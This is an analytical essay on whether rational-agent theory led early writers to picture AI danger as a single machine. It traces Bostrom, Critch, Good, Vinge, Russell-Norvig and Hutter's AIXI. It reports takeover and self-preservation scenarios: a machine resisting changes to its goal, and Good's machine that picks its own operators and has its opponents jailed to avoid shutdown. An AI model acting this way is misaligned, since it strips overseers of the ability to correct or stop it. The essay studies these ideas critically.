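# Rational-agent theory and the single-agent picture of AI danger

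## What a single-agent picture is, and what could explain it

Rational-agent theory uses mathematics and philosophy to model a decision-maker as choosing the action that best serves its goals, given its beliefs. Economists and mathematicians gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later borrowed it to design machines and to argue about what very capable machines might do to the people who built them.

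Most early writing on that danger describes one machine that acquires a goal nobody wanted it to have and pursues it too skilfully for anyone to stop. In this single-agent framing, the basic unit is one system with one goal, and other machines, companies and governments are only part of its surroundings. Early writers asked less often what would happen in a multipolar world, where several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power and have to take each other into account. Their reason for choosing the single-agent framing affects how it can be defended. If the mathematics of rational choice forced it on them, anyone who accepts the mathematics should accept the framing too, but if something else led them to it, the framing needs another defence.

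### One disaster, two tellings

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a disaster caused by a single superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Its well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goal system, and its top goal becomes manufacturing paperclips. It converts the Earth into paperclip factories, leaving people nowhere to live, and then starts on the rest of space. Nobody can correct the mistake, because the machine judges every option by its current goal and resists letting people change that goal, which would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom also thought the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" have no rival, since the step up from roughly human-level AI might take only days and the machine could then invent weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power.

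The story has no competitors, customers or regulator. Bostrom did warn that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it, but that warning still concerns which goal the one machine receives. It doesn't address why several groups might be building such machines at once, or whether their hurry would make a blunder more likely.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, written by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in 2021, describes a different route to much the same outcome. In his scenario, several technology companies sell management software so effective that managers hand most of their jobs over to it, and firms that hold back become less competitive. The automated firms trade fastest with each other, and together they eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods become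 very cheap, so there is no case against the firms under competition law, which is concerned with consumer welfare. Even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

Critch then changed the details. In one variant the software replaces engineers before managers. In another the banks automate themselves, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. The ending is the same each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out which steps. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and commented under the post as tkgilbert, described it in terms of roles. In his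 view, the structure of the market, with its monopolies, unions and regulators, explains such an outcome better than the conduct of any particular firm.

Critch's account is less detailed than Bostrom's. Critch wrote that each firm's objective is loosely to maximize production, while its true objective lies in a large and opaque network of trained parameters, but he did not elaborate. That true objective matters to the story. If each firm's software faithfully did what the shareholders wanted, the firm would still automate, compete and trade at full speed, but it is hard to see when it would spend its earnings on something that kills them. Either the software has goals that the owners did not want, in which case the story contains many instances of Bostrom's problem, or competition alone takes control away from the owners, in which case the reader needs to know how.

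Critch saw the two kinds of explanation as compatible, like chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Someone who focuses on the agents will want each of them to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, while someone who focuses on the process will want to ease the competitive pressure and change the rules for how firms deal with each other.

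The number of agents is also separate from the speed of the disaster. Critch's "flash war" ends almost at once: two countries threaten each other with annihilation, a detection system malfunctions, and everyone dies, whether or not a human had to approve the retaliation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a slow counterpart in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without human labour and thought. Labour earns around 60% of American GDP, and consumers, who mostly live on those earnings, account for around 70% of spending. Once machines do the work, these institutions depend less on people, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. This can happen without any machine seeking power. As late as August 2026, *Why do we need social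 singularity?* (2026) presented such gradual scenarios as a new class, in contrast to the sudden takeovers of conventional work, including Bostrom's. That distinction is based on speed, so it is only rough evidence of how many agents earlier writers had in mind.

### Agents, goals and principals

An agent, in the sense that most of these writers share, is anything that one can usefully describe as choosing: a person, a firm, a program. To say exactly what a rational agent chooses, the theory needs two functions. A utility function u gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent likes better. A probability function P gives the chance of each outcome if the agent takes a particular action. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability, and summed:

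EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

A rational agent takes the action for which this sum is highest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is rationality in choosing means to an end. The theory doesn't restrict the ends themselves, so a utility function can rank outcomes by the happiness of strangers or by the number of paperclips.

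The principal of an AI system is the person or body whose wishes it ought to serve, such as the programmers or their employer in Bostrom's story, or the shareholders in Critch's. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals its principals did not want. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, for how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. The drawback of this broader use is that an economy has no obvious principal and perhaps no goals, so a "misaligned economy" may simply be one that turns out badly for people, without anything in it aiming at that result.

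### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Few people could write down their own utility function. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive one from a person's choices between gambles.

Call a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one a lottery. If L and N are lotteries and p is a probability, then pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. Textbooks now usually state four axioms about an agent's preferences, in wording somewhat different from the original:

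- Completeness: of any two lotteries L and M, the agent prefers L, prefers M, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, then it ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if it ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, then for some probability p it is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: it ranks L at least as high as M exactly when it ranks pL + (1 − p)N at least as high as pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above zero. Mixing the same third thing into both sides changes nothing.

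The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not publish the full proof until the second edition, in 1947.

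Their own illustration used drinks, and it is easy to put numbers to it. Someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Set the utility of tea at 1 and of milk at 0. Now offer a choice between a certain cup of coffee and a gamble between tea and milk, and vary the odds until the person no longer cares which they get. Say that this happens at a 70% chance of tea. Coffee then has a utility of 0.7. Next comes a choice between two gambles:

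- Gamble A gives tea with probability 0.6 and milk with probability 0.4. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.
- Gamble B gives coffee with probability 0.8, tea with probability 0.1 and milk with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.66.

The theorem requires this person to take B, and we can show why without using utilities. The person values coffee exactly as much as a 70% chance of tea, so independence lets us replace the coffee in B with that chance. B then becomes a 66% chance of tea and a 34% chance of milk, which anyone who prefers tea to milk will take over a 60% chance of tea.

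The agent only has to choose as if it were maximizing something, without calculating anything or knowing what utility is. The theorem also doesn't show that any real agent obeys the axioms, and each of the more demanding axioms has critics. Someone who finds two goods incommensurable violates completeness, infinite values conflict with continuity, and some forms of risk aversion violate independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves allowed that it might be more realistic to leave some preferences undecided, and thought that how often this happens in individuals and organizations was an empirical question. They also treated probabilities as long-run frequencies. Other theorists treat them as an agent's degrees of belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on expected utility. Arguments about unprecedented machines depend on the second reading, because an unprecedented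 event has no long-run frequency. Coherence arguments, which came much later, address whether a very capable machine would be driven to obey the axioms.

### One will or several

The theorem makes no assumption about how many agents exist. Each axiom concerns a single set of preferences, so the theorem applies equally well to a world with one such agent or a billion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were not much interested in the solitary case. They described their attitude to utility as "mainly opportunistic". They needed numbers for outcomes so that they could study their main subject, what happens when several people pursue their own interests at once.

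Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained the difference with Robinson Crusoe. Alone on his island, Crusoe has certain goods and wants, and controls everything that matters except for things like the weather. He faces what they called an ordinary maximum problem, because he can assign probabilities to the weather and maximize the expected result. A trader in a market faces an outcome that also depends on other people, who choose with an eye to what the trader will do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems" and denied that the trader could treat the other participants statistically, as Crusoe treats the weather. Later theorists have been less strict and allow an agent to hold probabilities about a rival's moves, but the agent still has to get them by thinking about how the rival thinks. Adding a neighbour to the island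 therefore changes the kind of problem Crusoe faces, whereas more goods would only make it longer. A third person changes it again, since two can then combine against one.

Bostrom's machine is close to being a Crusoe. It can thwart any attempt to interfere with it, so it has no need to bargain and can treat other people's plans as part of its environment. Much of his story therefore depends on the assumption that the machine has no rival, and that assumption does not come from utility theory.

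In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. An equilibrium, as the mathematician John Nash defined it in the early 1950s, is a combination in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose two firms must each decide whether to keep human supervisors or let AI systems run the business. If both keep their supervisors, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one automates, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. If both automate, each gets 2. Automating gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to automate, even though both would do better if they both kept their supervisors. Each firm has maximized its own utility. The loss comes from the structure of the payoffs, so looking for an agent with the wrong goal would not reveal the cause.

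### Implying, easing, accompanying

People who connect rational-agent theory with the lone dangerous machine may be making any of three claims, which call for different evidence.

The boldest explanation is that rational-agent theory implies a single agent. Anyone who believes this has to derive it, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not enough on its own. The derivation would need another premise, such as that the first very capable machine will outpace all others.

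A more modest claim is that the theory made one agent easy to study. This is at least partly true, since maximizing one agent's utility is a simpler problem than solving a game. *why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that no group can be a rational agent in the theorem's exact sense, unless perhaps it has a dictator. That is too strong, because a group could also agree on a weight for each member's utility and maximize the weighted sum. But the theorem does not provide the weights. Each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out that their method gave no basis for comparing one person's utility with another's. A researcher who wanted clean results therefore had good reason to begin with one agent. Only AI-risk writers' own work and testimony can show whether they began there for that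 reason.

Another possibility is that the theory merely accompanied the framing. The early writers may have reasoned in terms of expected utility, as many educated people did, but had other reasons for thinking about one machine. If so, people who used the same mathematics but had different concerns should have studied many agents, and they have. Researchers have applied the game theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern to arms races, vaccination policy and salary negotiations. This is strong evidence against the claim that the theory implies a single-agent picture. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the theory makes such a picture easy to adopt, because a method can make one problem easy without making related problems intractable.

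The early writers may have focused on a single machine because of their ideas, meaning the theories, problems and methods they worked with. Another possible explanation is their social position, including who they were, who funded them and who they associated with. A third is that they understood the political side of AI but deliberately kept silent about it in public.

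## The ultraintelligent machine argument, 1959 to 1998

Later writers usually credit the British statistician Irving John Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence grows rapidly as machines design better machines. His case helps in judging the possible explanations because he knew the mathematics and also wrote about the politics. During the Second World War he broke German codes alongside the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The filmmaker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good was also a long-standing Bayesian, meaning that he treated probabilities as degrees of belief.

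In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM on the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons that would learn to classify shapes. Most of the lecture, published the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is about brains. Near the end, Good considered what would happen once somebody had spent perhaps $100 million to build a machine good enough to design a better one. He predicted an "explosion" in which machines would take over every problem in science and technology and people would no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

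This passage describes many machines. Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it approached a critical size. If so, the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, since it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He worried that the change would be sudden, but did not suggest that one machine would get ahead of the rest.

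Von Neumann, the co-founder of game theory, had used a similar image in lectures in 1949. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes them in a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. Von Neumann said that automata below a critical size can only build automata simpler than themselves. Above that size, each could build others more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive". He was also describing a growing population of machines.

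### The 1965 argument, step by step

The version that became famous is a single paragraph in a long paper about how brains and machines might represent meaning, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces at length, has five steps:

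1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

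The third step assumes, without stating it, that the machine's own design was within human reach. A machine that designs better than any person can presumably produce something better than people could have, but that will be better than the machine itself only if people could have designed the machine. This is a reasonable assumption if people built it. The fourth step assumes more. For a long run of improvements, each new machine has to be better at design by enough to overcome whatever makes the next improvement harder. Good did not argue for this in the paragraph. A few years earlier he had mentioned that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organize, just as firms and countries can grow too large, but he thought there were better explanations for the limits of human intelligence.

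These steps don't require a utility function. The argument compares abilities, and the machine's goals matter only in the final condition, about docility. Someone could reject all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still accept that a machine with greater design ability would build machines that surpass it at design.

The argument doesn't require a single machine either. In the definition, "a machine" refers to a kind of thing, and the third step uses the plural "machines". Only the conclusion mentions "the first ultraintelligent machine", and there can be a first even if others soon follow. Suppose ten laboratories each complete an ultraintelligent machine in the same month. All ten machines can design better ones, human intelligence still falls behind, and human inventors are just as redundant as with one.

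The number of machines matters more for Good's condition about docility. If the only machine explains to its owners how to control it, they control the only ultraintelligence in existence. But if there are ten machines, each equally docile towards a different owner, every owner has to worry about the other nine. All ten would satisfy Good's condition, and their owners could still use them to fight a war. Readers who treat the condition as sufficient for safety, which is more than Good claimed, are assuming there is only one machine or one owner.

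The argument needs another premise, about how fast a lead grows, to show that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the only one. Suppose that the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and that each successor needs half as long as the one before. The whole series then takes two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A rival that starts six months late has only reached its third machine by then, so the leader's modest lead has grown without bound. But if every generation takes a full year, the same rival is never more than one generation behind. In his paragraph, Good gives no rate and doesn't discuss whether a rival could copy the leader's designs. Bostrom later supplied a timescale, perhaps a matter of days, and in 2008 the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated whether an explosion would stay in one place.

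### One machine under the United Nations

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had already considered how many machines there would be. He suggested first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The resulting machines would cause overpopulation by curing diseases and unemployment by designing cheap robots. They would need to offer useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence created.

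Good expected a single machine partly for a technical reason. He thought it would be economical for the machines to communicate so closely that they acted together, which would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members rely on slow speech. He expected the arrangement to be hierarchical. If the communication was close enough, he thought, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

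This is a fair point about hardware, but it doesn't settle how many agents there are. Rational choice theory identifies an agent by a single set of preferences, wherever the computing takes place. Two machines with opposed goals and a fast connection are still two agents who can negotiate quickly. A thousand machines with the same goal might count as one agent even if they rarely communicated.

Good's other reason was political. He thought there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. He started from a world with several machines and several powers, and proposed a single machine to remove the danger of conflict between them. In Bostrom's 2003 story, the machine has no rivals to begin with.

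Good also imagined how the remedy might come about. If America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government and added, "Oracles of the world unite!" The tone is playful and he guessed 1978 for the date, so the scenario should not carry too much weight as a forecast.

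Good's idea has a large gap if taken seriously. If each machine is loyal to its own government, the machines will continue their governments' disputes at the summit. If they merge regardless of what their governments want, both governments have lost control of them, and Good was hoping that this would turn out well. Even two machines that wanted to merge would have to agree on how much weight the combined machine should give to each side's goals, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not determine those weights.

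Good wrote this essay at almost the same time as the famous paper, which he based on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished in first draft that April. New theory is therefore unlikely to have narrowed his view in between. More likely, he was writing for different readers. The essay was about social implications, while the paper set out a theory of the brain for an annual volume on computing.

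### Arms races and captured institutions

Other writers of the 1960s described how competition between nations could put a single machine in control. lukeprog quotes Cade, who argued in 1966 that any nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly rise to world domination. Every major nation would therefore have to surrender its government to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by a nation that had already done so, and the process would end in one supreme authority over the whole Earth. The same year, Dennis Feltham Jones published the novel *Colossus*, in which America and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of them takes control.

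Cade's argument, unlike Good's five steps, explains why governments would build something they had reason to fear. It also shows that a writer can describe a world that ends up with one ruler without describing the danger in terms of one agent. Bostrom later called such a world order a singleton. In Cade's version, the singleton results from a contest among states, so anyone who wanted to prevent it would have to deal with the contest.

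Good (1970) returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. He predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerized international cooperation, so he was still considering relations between states.

In his best-known passage from that paper, which lukeprog quotes, Good answers people who thought they could switch the machine off. He wrote that the machine could recommend who should operate it, suggest paying the operators well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they should watch that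 of politicians.

The story has one machine with a hidden purpose, but every move in it works through people. The moves depend on appointments, salaries, public ridicule and prisons, and each could fail if someone refused to cooperate. A rule against appointing operators the machine recommends would block the first move without changing the machine. Good didn't draw that conclusion, but his story includes more of the institutional setting than Bostrom's does.

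In the same paper Good wrote that if people became extinct, a "society of machines" might go on in a complex and interesting way. He put the utility of this world at zero if the machines were not conscious, which was higher than the negative utility he gave to societies where a few live in luxury and most in misery. He used utility to judge whole societies, but it played no part in his account of how a machine would take control.

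### Solomonoff's timetable and Vinge's four routes

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) set out a timetable for the expected rapid growth. His first milestone was the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, and he listed six more. He expected a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035, and self-improving machines 5 to 10 years after that. The last milestones were machines far more capable than a single human.

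Solomonoff's milestones mark stages in the development of a technology rather than of a single machine, although he used a single human being as a measure of what machines could do. He placed self-improvement well before machines with general human ability, whereas Good's explosion begins when a machine surpasses everyone at everything. If Solomonoff was right about the order, no one machine has to set off the growth, and people and machines would share research for years. He ended with suggestions for making good use of rapid technological growth, which is a task for a society.

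Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, presented the idea to a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. By "the Singularity" he meant the point at which entities with greater than human intelligence drive progress, so that people's existing models of the world no longer apply. Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), described four routes to it:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
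- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as one superhuman entity.
- Connections between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Only the first route is close to Good's machine. The superhuman intelligence in the second would be humanity, or a large part of it, together with its machines; in the third, a person with a computer; and in the fourth, a person alone. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and he thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

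He had hoped that these routes would be safer, but he couldn't be sure. Amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly. A machine built from scratch might be more benign. He also warned that software for running meetings, if used in politics, would strengthen whoever wrote the rules. All these worries are about power among people, which a description of one machine with one goal leaves out.

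Vinge also argued that competition would keep development going. Every advance in automation, he thought, brings such economic, military or even artistic advantages that a government which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected competition to undermine safety too, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so the more dangerous models would be favoured. Critch's later production web relies mainly on the same mechanism. But Vinge asserted this argument more than he demonstrated it. He did not consider whether governments could agree on limits and verify compliance, and he treated human competitiveness as fixed.

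At the end of the paper, Vinge returned to Good's 1962 idea that communication determines how many minds there are. He expected superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He wrote that ordinary notions of good and evil assume "isolated, immutable minds" with only weak connections between them. A theory that assigns fixed preferences to each agent makes a similar assumption, and would be hard to apply to minds that could divide and recombine within a day.

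### "Survival" becomes "extinction"

In 1998 Good received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award, and the organizers asked him for a short biography. He wrote it in the third person, and nobody read it out at the ceremony. His long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who published part of it.

In the biography, Good recalled opening his 1965 paper, during the Cold War, with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". His reason was that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he added that he thought "we are lemmings".

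Good himself therefore named international competition, and it was not Barrat's interpretation. Competition was Good's reason for thinking that people cannot prevent a takeover. He gave no separate reason why machines that had taken over would cause extinction, so that explanation has to come from his older worries about their aims and motivation. In his final view, rivalry among states explained why the machines would be built, and the machines' own goals presumably explained the harm. The evidence is a few sentences that Barrat transcribed from a private copy, and "suspects" is a cautious word.

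Barrat, who had previously counted Good among the optimists, presented the statement as a late reversal. Good's confidence had certainly changed, but he had already raised the possibility of extermination in 1959 and of conflict between machines in 1962. He had also hoped in 1962 that rival powers would end up with one machine under common control, and by 1998 he had evidently stopped expecting anyone to achieve that.

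### How others quoted the passage

Barrat complained that people who quote the 1965 paragraph almost always leave out the opening sentence about survival and the condition about docility. The website organism.earth does end the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make", which drops the condition and makes the claim unconditional. But "almost always" is too strong, because two of the most influential people to have used the passage included the condition. Vinge quoted it in 1993, and Bostrom quoted it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in an extract that appears on Bookmate.

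Quoting only the 1965 paper also left out, less obviously, what Good had written elsewhere. Vinge complained that Good had captured the runaway process but "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". His reference list includes the 1965 paper but not the 1962 essay or the 1970 paper, where Good had described a machine getting its opponents imprisoned. Barrat did quote the 1962 essay on overpopulation and unemployment, but his extract left out the United Nations and the meeting of the American and Russian machines. A reader who knew Good only through such quotations would see the phrase "the first ultraintelligent machine" without learning that he had treated a single machine as something for governments to bring about.

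Paraphrase also changed how Good's machines improve. In his famous paragraph, they design other machines. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarized him as proposing that machines would one day be smart enough "to make themselves smarter". The paper introduced the work of the Singularity Institute, which was founded in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A machine that improves itself is easy to picture as one agent with one lasting goal, while a machine that designs a successor has to consider what the successor will want. Good noticed this difficulty in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

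## The rational agent in AI textbooks and in AIXI, 1995 to 2016

Solomonoff, Good and Vinge wrote about very capable machines without defining them exactly. In the mid-1990s a popular textbook gave AI researchers a common picture of an intelligent agent, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter later defined an ideal version of that agent mathematically. Both describe one decision-maker and its surroundings. If rational-agent theory led people to imagine AI danger as a single machine, its influence should be easiest to find here.

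### The agent in the textbook

In the "Intelligent Agents" chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) defined a rational agent as one that "does the right thing". As a first approximation, they took the right action to be the one that will make the agent most successful, and they called the criterion of success a performance measure. For a delivery robot, it might be the number of parcels that arrive undamaged in a day. Their diagram shows one agent and one environment. The agent receives percepts through its sensors and acts through its effectors, and everything else belongs to the environment.

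AI at the time was a collection of techniques for search, logic, planning, learning, language and vision. The idea of an agent gave them a common purpose, since each can help turn what an agent perceives into a good choice of action. Subramanian (1994), in *A review of Russell and Norvig's new AI text*, noted that people had often defined AI around the dream of intelligent agents, but she thought this was the first book to present the field's technical results that way to a broad scientific audience. The frame was loose enough that a teacher could skip the passages about agents and still give a thorough course in AI.

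The diagram allows for other agents by treating them as part of the environment. In chess, the environment includes the opponent as well as the board. The usual method for chess programs assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the agent. That assumption is reasonable when one side's gain is the other's loss, but not for two traders who could both profit from a deal.

Researchers in distributed AI, by contrast, started with several agents. Since about 1980 they had been designing ways for programs to divide up work. In the contract net, a well-known example, one program announces a job, others bid for it, and the first awards it to the best bidder. By the 1990s some researchers were using game theory to write rules of negotiation for programs with different owners. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of how to design and build agents, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) reported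 that the concept of an agent had become important in mainstream computer science as well as in AI.

In 1995 there was already a literature on systems of many machines, but it mostly offered methods for coordinating modest programs. Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that would still make sense for a machine far beyond human ability, which this literature had not done.

### AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) asked what the best possible agent would do if it had unlimited computing power but did not know its environment in advance, and he called his answer AIXI. He pointed out that unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial but doesn't do the same for driving a car, because nobody has defined that problem exactly.

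AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI aims to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. Hutter modelled the agent and the environment as two programs that each read what the other writes, a symmetrical arrangement until the reward makes one of them the agent. His practical reason for this asymmetry was that "eventually we (humans) will be the environment", and people want to tell the machine what is good, not the other way round.

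If the agent knew how its environment worked, it could maximize expected reward. Hutter regarded this part as standard decision theory, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's book among other works. For an unknown environment, he used Solomonoff's method of prediction. The agent considers every program that might be producing what it observes and gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit program. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. The agent discards programs that contradict what it has already observed.

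In cycle k, AIXI takes the action that this formula picks out, where curly brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

- k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's lifetime.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k.
- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
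- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the sequence of observations and rewards that q produces in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ.
- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce one particular sequence, including everything that has happened so far.
- Each Σ{or} averages over what the environment might send back, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best action.
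- arg max returns the best action itself, where max would return its value.

The formula is therefore a long version of the expected-utility sum, with reward in place of utility and program weights in place of probabilities. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), also by Hutter, describes the last sum as Solomonoff's distribution with actions added.

Hutter argued that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he presented its universal optimality as a claim he expected to hold, not as a theorem. He also gave an example that shows a limit on what any such agent can achieve. The agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none, and the action that leads to heaven in one possible environment leads to hell in the other. No agent can do well in both environments, because it cannot learn from a wrong choice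 in time to correct it.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its actions exactly. A program could produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but it could not indicate when they had. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter therefore described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition" than an algorithm. He had also designed a version limited to programs of up to length l and running time t, but its computing time is proportional to t × 2^l, so it doubles with each extra bit of length.

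### Scoring intelligence

AIXI also gave Hutter a way to rank agents, by how much reward they could expect across all environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, developed the ranking into a numerical score. Informally, they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score if the score and AIXI use the same universal machine.

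The choice of machine can bring in a bias that the formula was supposed to remove. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a suitable choice can make any one environment count for half of the score and all the others together for almost nothing. The machine runs the favoured environment when it reads the one-bit program "1", and it runs any other environment only after a long string of zeros, which makes the other programs long and their weights tiny. Hibbard also questioned the use of Occam's razor, arguing that short programs make good answers, but in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer ones may be harder and deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and decision-making but also rejects Occam's razor as a basis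 for the score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, noted that nobody can turn the measure directly into a test, because a program can only approach its value in the limit.

The score also applies to one agent at a time. Some of the environments may contain other agents, but the score does not measure how well a group does together. In the earlier automation game, the two firms could still suffer their shared loss even if their managers were more intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense.

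### A player inside a program

A small example shows what happens to another player in AIXI's calculation. Suppose that AIXI has a lifetime of three cycles. In each cycle it chooses heads or tails and then sees a coin. The reward is 1 if the coin matches its choice and 0 if it doesn't. The real AIXI considers every program, but suppose that only two are possible:

- Program A is 10 bits long and always shows heads.
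- Program B is 12 bits long and contains another player, who wants the coins to differ and expects AIXI to repeat itself. This player shows heads first, and after that the opposite of AIXI's previous choice.

Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length matters here. The weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of four to one, so AIXI starts with a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

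Both programs begin with heads, so choosing heads guarantees a reward of 1. In the second cycle, A shows heads again but B shows tails. Choosing heads then has an expected reward of 0.8, against 0.2 for tails. The second coin identifies the program, so AIXI can be sure of matching the third. The expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8. If AIXI opened with tails instead, it would lose the first reward, both programs would show heads in the second cycle, and it would still be unsure about the third. The best it could expect would be 0 + 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so AIXI opens with heads.

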